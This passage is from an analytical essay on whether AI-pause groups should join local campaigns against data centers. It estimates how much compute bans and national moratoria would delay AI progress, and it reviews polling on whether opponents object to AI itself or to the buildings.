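A simple illustration helps to check the size of the number. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimated how fast the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing. Suppose a ban removes a share f of this new capacity, after subtracting whatever companies build elsewhere. New capacity is then only 1 − f of what it would have been, and it needs log2(1/(1 − f)) doublings to catch up. At nine months per doubling:

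delay = 9 months × log2(1/(1 − f))

If a ban removes 1% of the world's new capacity, the delay is about four days, which is ten to twenty times Narayanan's figure of 5 to 10 hours. For the formula to match his figure, the ban would have to remove only about 0.05% to 0.1%, which might be right for a small state.

Part of the gap could also come from counting only new chips. Companies keep their old chips, so after a one-year ban with f at 1%, their total compute would be about 0.6% lower than without the ban, a delay of a little over two days. After the ban, the missing chips would be a shrinking share of the total, so a year later the delay would be about 23 hours.

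### From compute to capabilities

Narayanan's estimate is about AI progress, which also comes from better algorithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that the compute needed for the same result falls by a factor of about 3.5 each year as algorithms improve. If new compute doubles every nine months, it grows about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these rates mean that compute, adjusted for better algorithms, grows almost ninefold a year. On that assumption, a 23-hour delay in compute delays capabilities by about ten hours.

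This matches the top of Narayanan's range, but he may have reached his figure differently. The calculation also assumes that algorithms would improve just as fast with less compute. They probably would not, because researchers need chips to test their ideas, and some improvements help only in large training runs.

A developer of the AI Futures Model, a mathematical model for forecasting AI progress, simulated a much larger disruption, in which the compute available for training and experiments stopped growing entirely. The developer looked at the date the model predicted for an "Automated Coder", which AI Futures Project defines as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

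| Growth in training and experiment compute | Predicted Automated Coder |
| --- | --- |
| Continues | 2030 |
| Stops at the start of 2027 | 2039 |
| Stops at the start of 2029 | March 2031 |

A freeze in 2027 delays the milestone by about nine years, and one in 2029 by about one year. The earlier freeze causes a longer delay because it prevents years of growth in compute before the milestone, whereas by 2029 the companies already have most of what they need. Three months after publishing the model, AI Futures Project reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, had moved his median date for the milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. If he is right, even a complete freeze in 2027 would probably delay the milestone by much less than nine years.

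These results depend on many guesses about how research works, and the freeze in the model is stricter than any bill in Congress. Still, they suggest that a large and lasting cut in compute could also slow progress in algorithms, which gives pause groups a reason to care about compute that Narayanan's figure does not provide.

Some AI improvements would continue even if data centers were blocked. One supporter of moratoria points out that companies can get better results from a finished model by improving its instructions and the software around it. Early evidence suggests that written instructions for a task raise the success rate of AI agents by roughly 16 percentage points. Testing such instructions takes some compute, but much less than training a new model.

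### A national moratorium

Masley says he could be badly wrong mainly if local opposition builds into a national moratorium with strict export controls to limit China's ability to catch up. He considers such a policy "within the window of possibly good governance of AI", though he isn't sure.

The same formula gives a rough idea of why it might matter. Suppose the United States would otherwise install three quarters of the world's new AI compute. The table's last column accounts for chips companies already have.

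| Illustration | Share of new world capacity lost | Setback in new capacity | Setback in total compute after one year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A ban in one state | 1% | 4 days | 2 days |
| Bans in states with 41% of planned American capacity, none of which moves | 31% | 5 months | 3 months |
| A national moratorium, with half of the capacity moving abroad | 37.5% | 6 months | 3 months |
| A national moratorium, with nothing moving abroad | 75% | 18 months | 8 months |

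If a national moratorium lasted several years, the setback in total compute would rise toward 18 months. The setback for American companies could be longer, because this average includes foreign companies, which would keep building. Capabilities could be delayed less than compute, for the reasons above.

Export controls explain the difference between the last two rows. Without them, companies could ship the chips to data centers in other countries, where the United States would have less power to regulate what the companies trained. As written, the export ban in the Sanders bill meets Masley's condition.

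The bill's effect also depends on whether its ban on upgrades covers existing data centers. The bill's text seems to include them, but the sponsors' summary, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section*, describes a ban on "the construction or upgrading of all new AI data center projects". If the ban covers only new projects, companies could gain a lot of compute by putting faster chips into existing data centers.

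AI companies could stockpile chips during a moratorium and install them quickly when it ended, which would make up part of the delay. A U.S. moratorium would not apply to Chinese developers, who could use the time to catch up. In mid-2025, though, the United States had about five times as much AI compute as China.

David Krueger, a machine learning researcher at the University of Montreal, wants an immediate, indefinite and international moratorium on AI development, but he says that a moratorium on new data centers "isn't enough". In *The midterms weren’t really about data centers*, Krueger (2026) favors targeting the chips. He and his co-authors propose that factories stop making chips that can train AI and instead make chips that can only run approved models. They estimate that governments could locate and control more than 99.9% of the existing chips.

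This would address the problem that companies can switch their existing chips from inference to training, which a construction ban can't prevent. Like PauseAI's plan to restrict chipmaking machines, it would require a few governments to cooperate.

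## Does joining data center campaigns strengthen or dilute the case for a pause?

Nobody appears to have measured whether working with data center opponents wins supporters for an AI pause or draws attention away from it. Polls suggest that most opponents care mainly about what a data center does to their bills, water and neighborhood. But so many people oppose data centers that even the minority who mention AI as a reason probably outnumber the members of pause groups many times over.

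### What the campaigns could offer

Pause groups don't have enough voters behind them to make politicians listen. PauseAI has only thousands of supporters and volunteers. At a PauseAI conference in Brussels in February 2026, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with the group's position but asked for more public support. PauseAI's leaders think this is typical. In their view, a politician hears a convincing briefing about extinction but does nothing, because acting has downsides and no constituent has written in about it.

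American data center opponents have plenty of voters on their side. More than 530 counties and municipalities have restricted or banned data centers, according to TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026), and opponents won almost all of November's local votes on data centers.

A data center moratorium can also include demands about AI itself. The Sanders bill would halt construction until Congress required federal review of AI products. That demand has probably received more attention as part of a fight over data centers than it would have alone.

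### A safety clause in a county ban

In June 2026, a supporter of Alex Bores's campaign for Congress suggested adding safety demands to local bans too. The supporter did not think a data center moratorium was good policy, but could tolerate parts of one if it strengthened opposition to AI and gave people worried about extinction a stake in the result.

One supporter imagined asking a relative on a county commission to add to a data center ban a clause forbidding AI companies to ship untested models to the county. The supporter expected the relative to object that this was a matter for the state, but didn't mind, because a legal fight would get people thinking about what an "untested model" is. A ballot measure could include a similar clause on frontier models, which would put the message in front of many voters even if the measure failed.

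No county or state appears to have adopted such a clause, and a county would have trouble enforcing one. Counties have only the powers their states give them. These usually include zoning and building permits, so a county can often refuse a data center because of its noise or water use, but they seldom cover software that residents use through the internet. A company could also argue that the clause conflicted with state law or interfered with commerce between states.

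A court might strike out the clause and leave the moratorium standing, but the clause would still give developers another reason to sue. Small governments can't always afford that. Officials in Saline Township, Michigan, voted to reject a data center backed by OpenAI and Oracle, and the developers sued the town of 3,000 people and forced a settlement that let the project go ahead, as Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, recount. (This is Nathan Sanders, not the senator.)

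A county has a stronger legal position when it acts as a customer. It could refuse to buy AI systems for its own offices unless they had been independently tested. It could probably also require a developer to disclose whether a site will train models, especially if it justified the requirement by the site's electricity demand, since training and inference load the grid differently. And it could pass a nonbinding resolution asking the state or Congress to require testing.

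States have much broader powers. New York's RAISE Act regulates frontier developers, and a state ballot measure could in principle do the same, although it would face federal attempts to override state AI laws. About half the states, including New York, do not let citizens put laws on the ballot. Many of the others, including California, limit each measure to a single subject. California's courts have usually interpreted that rule generously, but a measure that combined a ban on data center construction with a rule on AI models would invite a legal challenge.

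The supporter thought most voters might not know about the clause in a ballot measure, and was fine with that. But the clause can't get voters thinking about untested models if they don't notice it. Residents who only wanted to stop a data center would also be taking on legal risk for someone else's message, and they might reasonably refuse.

### Credit for being tough on AI

Masley fears that voters would consider a candidate who wants to ban data centers tougher on AI than one who wants heavy regulation of AI companies to prevent catastrophe. A politician who has passed a moratorium, or just campaigned for one, gets credit for doing something. The next politician to propose regulating frontier models is then asking for a second AI law, which may seem unnecessary. Masley says he really doesn't know whether this will happen, and that the public could get both a moratorium and regulation of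 frontier models.

Schneier and Sanders have a similar worry, though they care about corporate power and regard much of the talk of AI safety as marketing. They suspect AI companies may be counting on the data center fights, because the companies can do without a good share of their proposed sites and the fights distract people from their plans to take over whole industries.

So far there is little sign that data center moratoria are crowding out AI regulation. Senator Sanders introduced his superintelligence bill six months after his data center bill, and Food & Water Watch has campaigned for both. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's surveys, the share of people who wanted more AI regulation held steady while opposition to local data centers grew. If the data center fights were reducing demand for AI regulation, that share should have fallen. But it may be too early to tell, since New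 York's statewide moratorium was only five days old when the second survey ended.

Texas is a better example of what Masley fears. Governor Abbott's short-lived pause on approvals let him show voters that he was doing something but put no limits on AI models, and he still lost.

Opponents might also settle for terms unrelated to AI models. Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Washington lobbying group, commissioned a survey of 2,202 registered voters in July. According to *Data Center National Polling* (2026), 57% preferred clear rules on transparency, community input and electricity bills, while 23% preferred a moratorium on all new data centers. Asked about a project that disclosed its electricity use, paid for its own grid infrastructure and went through public review, 58% would let it go ahead and 24% would stop it.

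The survey's first result is headed "Voters choose guardrails over moratoriums". This suggests which outcome the group prefers, but doesn't state that the group opposes moratoriums. Although the group is a safety organization, all six concerns it tested were about costs, water, noise or public input, and it didn't ask data center opponents about AI models.

Some opponents of data centers would drop their opposition for money. In a June survey of more than 3,200 adults for the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), at the University of Virginia, people who did not support a local data center said how large a one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median was $10,000, and 22% would want more than $1 million. Answers about hypothetical prices are unreliable, but someone who opposed a data center because AI might kill everyone would presumably not change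 their mind for $10,000.

Masley also objects to what the campaigns teach people to believe. Some critics think AI is dangerous because it is capable, while others think it is wasteful and useless. He has found that people who believe a chatbot's answer wastes a shocking amount of energy have trouble believing that the technology behind it is powerful. A campaign that recruited them would have to persuade them that AI works before persuading them that it might get out of control.

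He also warns that safety advocates who repeat false claims about data centers' water use would lose the trust they need for their own, much stranger claims. Partisan division is another risk. The Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* describes a July poll in which 53% of Kamala Harris's voters but only 33% of Donald Trump's opposed a data center within three miles of home.

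### Who would steer a joint movement

In the discussion of PauseAI's June 2026 funding appeal, a reader passed on a concern from a group chat that the movement was gathering a great deal of political will, but that the people gathering it were not especially skilled at politics. The concern was that more skilled people would probably take control of it, and that they had no particular reason to want what PauseAI wants.

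The reader gave the example of the Interstate Commerce Commission, which was supposed to protect the public from railroad companies but which the railroads may have ended up using to suppress competition. The leading AI companies could similarly set up a sham body to regulate themselves and get it a say in which AI research a treaty allows. They could then block everyone else's research and continue their own under an exception for safety work. A movement that had only ever demanded a halt might mistake this for a real one.

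Another reader replied that even this outcome would be less of a race than no regulation. The first reader did not think the objection was a good reason to give up on advocacy, but wanted to know PauseAI's plan.

PauseAI's leaders accepted that capture was a real threat and described several safeguards. They want one clear demand, backed by careful policy drafting from other organizations, so that supporters can tell when someone has tampered with it. PauseAI divides power between the global body and the chapters, so nobody can take over the movement by persuading a single leader or a few overstretched volunteers. Staying nonpartisan makes it harder for a political party to draw away a large part of the membership.

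They also distinguish PauseAI from a crowd that shares a grievance but has no clear demand, and give Occupy Wall Street as an example. A volunteer director described how the safeguards worked in one case. Someone had proposed ethical investment guidelines that would consider companies' contributions to catastrophic risk. When the director raised the idea at a meeting of national chapters, a representative with experience in climate campaigns warned within minutes that companies could exploit it, and gave examples from greenwashing.

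These are sensible protections for PauseAI, but most of them would not work in a coalition. PauseAI can take its name away from a chapter that departs from its position, but it has no such control over Food & Water Watch or a county residents' group, and it would have far fewer members than its partners. The fixed demand would still help, because PauseAI could check a joint statement against it and refuse to sign one that conflicted with it.

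Humans First has already drifted from AI safety to data centers, much as the reader feared, although its new leaders were invited. Schneier and Sanders want political organizers to shift their focus from "hyperbolic discussion of AI superintelligence" to the wealth and power of technology companies. Pause groups that joined the data center campaigns would compete with people like them to define what the campaigns are about.

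PauseAI's supporters answer that public anger about AI is growing anyway, and that if PauseAI doesn't organize it, someone less worried about extinction will. This is a good argument for building a movement, but a weaker one for joining a movement that other organizations already lead.

### Do opponents object to AI or to buildings?

The supporter who proposed the safety clauses thought that people worried most about lost jobs and the power of technology companies, and that they fought data centers because those were fights they could win. A critic thought opposition to AI and opposition to data centers were less connected than that, and most of the polling supports the critic's view.

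Heatmap, a climate and energy news site, tells voters that data centers power the internet, apps and AI, and asks whether they would support one near their home. In its fall 2025 poll, 44% said yes and 42% said no. By August 2026, 75% of 2,045 registered voters said no, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026).

A larger Heatmap poll in May surveyed 4,118 registered voters. According to Heatmap's *Most Americans Want a National Data Center Moratorium*, more than half blamed data centers for much of the rise in electricity prices, and nearly half were pessimistic about how AI would affect their lives. Either view could explain the opposition. But Masley notes that when people could write their own reasons for opposing data centers, very few gave one that resembled a concern about AI safety.

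In a March survey, Gallup asked 1,000 adults about a data center "to support artificial intelligence", which made the connection to AI explicit. In April, it asked 2,054 members of its panel to explain their views in their own words. (Both sample sizes are from The Verge Today, 2026.) Half of the opponents mentioned resource use, about a fifth mentioned quality of life, a similar share mentioned economic costs, and 16% mentioned pollution. Gallup attributes most of the remaining opposition to concerns about AI.

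In a separate post about the polls, Masley points out that 14% of opponents expressed negative views of AI and 13% had specific concerns about it. Gallup did not say how far the two groups overlap, so between 14% and 27% of opponents mentioned AI. Masley concludes that the backlash is mostly about data centers. He admits this conclusion is convenient for him, and he withdrew one piece of evidence after a reader showed he had misread it.

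Pause groups could find the same figures encouraging. If 71% of adults oppose a local data center and 14% to 27% of those opponents mention AI, then opponents who mention AI make up 10% to 19% of all adults, or roughly 25 to 50 million people. Most of them are probably not thinking about extinction, but PauseAI US has never had an audience close to that size.

Other evidence suggests that opponents are thinking more about the buildings than about AI. In April, Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) tested two versions of a question on 2,702 registered voters. When the question mentioned AI, 55% opposed building data centers nationally, compared with 51% when it didn't. The difference was minimal for local construction. But many voters presumably thought of AI even when the question didn't mention it.

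Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026), in *The Infrastructure Divide*, used a language model to sort 798 Reddit posts about data centers by stance, then grouped the arguments in the opposing discussions. Resource use made up 43% and secretive or disputed siting 34%. The rest was mostly about politics and corporate accountability. Reddit users are not typical voters, but they could have raised superintelligence, and it did not form a group of its own.

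The Annenberg surveys are more informative because they compare people who feel differently about AI. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 54% expected it to be bad for the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. But the two groups opposed a local data center at similar rates, 64% of nonusers and 60% of heavy users. If fear of AI were driving this opposition, heavy users should object much less.

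### Data centers as a stand-in for AI

Many commentators think people are fighting data centers because they can't fight AI directly. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) describes data centers as "the proxy for citizen feedback on AI itself", but its evidence is mostly quotations from the press.

Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) reports a survey of 6,872 registered voters by Milltown Partners, a communications firm that advises leading AI companies. Only 8% of data center opponents knew of one near their home. Axios treats this as a sign of wider anger about AI, but people far from any data center can still worry about the national electricity supply or future projects.

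In Texas, the groups that most oppose data centers also tend to be the most pessimistic about AI, as Henson (2026), in *Texans’ Opposition to Data Centers Aligns with Their Ambivalence Toward AI*, found in a June poll:

| Group | Oppose a data center in their community | Expect AI to hurt the economy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Democrats | 71% | 61% |
| Independents | 62% | 47% |
| Republicans | 44% | 40% |
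| Rural residents | 62% | 55% |
| Suburban residents | 60% | 54% |
| Urban residents | 45% | 36% |

Henson thinks skepticism about AI is probably contributing to the opposition, though the pollsters did not ask people why they opposed data centers. Rural Texans could dislike AI and data centers for different reasons.

The best evidence for the stand-in theory is a randomized experiment in the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), which compared data centers with warehouses, nuclear power plants and landfills. Its researchers concluded that people weigh the pros and cons of the other three, but judge the whole AI industry when they consider a data center. This fits Masley's observation that Americans are much happier to have an Amazon warehouse nearby than a data center, even though Amazon builds both.

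The institute's June survey may explain why the polls seem to conflict. In their own words, opponents most often wrote about water, resources and the environment. But when asked about five possible influences, including AI development, close to 80% of opponents said all five had affected their judgment. Many people who don't bring up AI themselves will, when asked, apparently agree that it matters. Pause groups would have an easier time talking to them than Masley's reading suggests, although agreeing that AI matters falls far short of wanting to halt its development.

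Even opponents who have AI in mind usually worry about something other than extinction. Of 13 areas in the summer Annenberg survey, people expected AI to do the most harm to privacy, followed by children's safety online and jobs. A pause on frontier training would do little to protect privacy or children's safety, since existing models would stay in use.

### Whether opponents become supporters

Research on social movements offers only indirect evidence. PauseAI's leaders cite the sociologist Doug McAdam's 1986 study of Freedom Summer, a dangerous civil rights campaign in Mississippi. All of the applicants believed in the cause, and those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in their ties to other participants and their experience of organizing, not in the strength of their convictions. A joint campaign would create such ties. But the applicants already shared a goal, so the study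 doesn't show whether someone fighting a data center over water would come to support an AI pause.

PauseAI's leaders also rely on research by Damon Centola, who found that people adopt risky or controversial positions after repeated contact with several people they trust. They expect their volunteers to spread concern about extinction in this way. But the volunteers would be influenced too, and one who spent every week with data center opponents might well come to care more about data centers.

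One director at PauseAI Australia estimates that about half of those who join care much less about extinction than about other risks or grievances. The share would surely be higher among people recruited at a zoning hearing, since those who joined PauseAI Australia chose a group whose main subject is extinction. The estimate is an impression, and it doesn't cover how many of these members change their minds after a year in the group.

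PauseAI UK's London march with opponents of data centers could have provided better evidence, but nobody seems to have surveyed the marchers before and after. Food & Water Watch moved toward the safety position in 2026 when it backed a ban on superintelligence, and Humans First moved the other way. There is no sign that a pause group persuaded Food & Water Watch, which is at least as likely to have followed Senator Sanders, whose data center bill it already had reason to like.

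The case for joining would be weaker if recruits stopped participating once the local project was canceled, or if legislators who voted for data center moratoria were less likely than similar colleagues to vote for frontier AI bills. Many states have considered moratoria, so researchers may soon have enough votes to test the second possibility.

Real progress toward a national moratorium with strict export controls would weaken Masley's case. The fear of capture would be easier to dismiss if a joint campaign's safety requirement survived negotiations and became law.

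An easier test would start by asking why 24% of voters in ARI's survey would stop a data center even if it disclosed its electricity use, covered its own costs and went through public review. ARI did not ask them. If many of them gave AI as the reason, pause groups would know whom to approach first.
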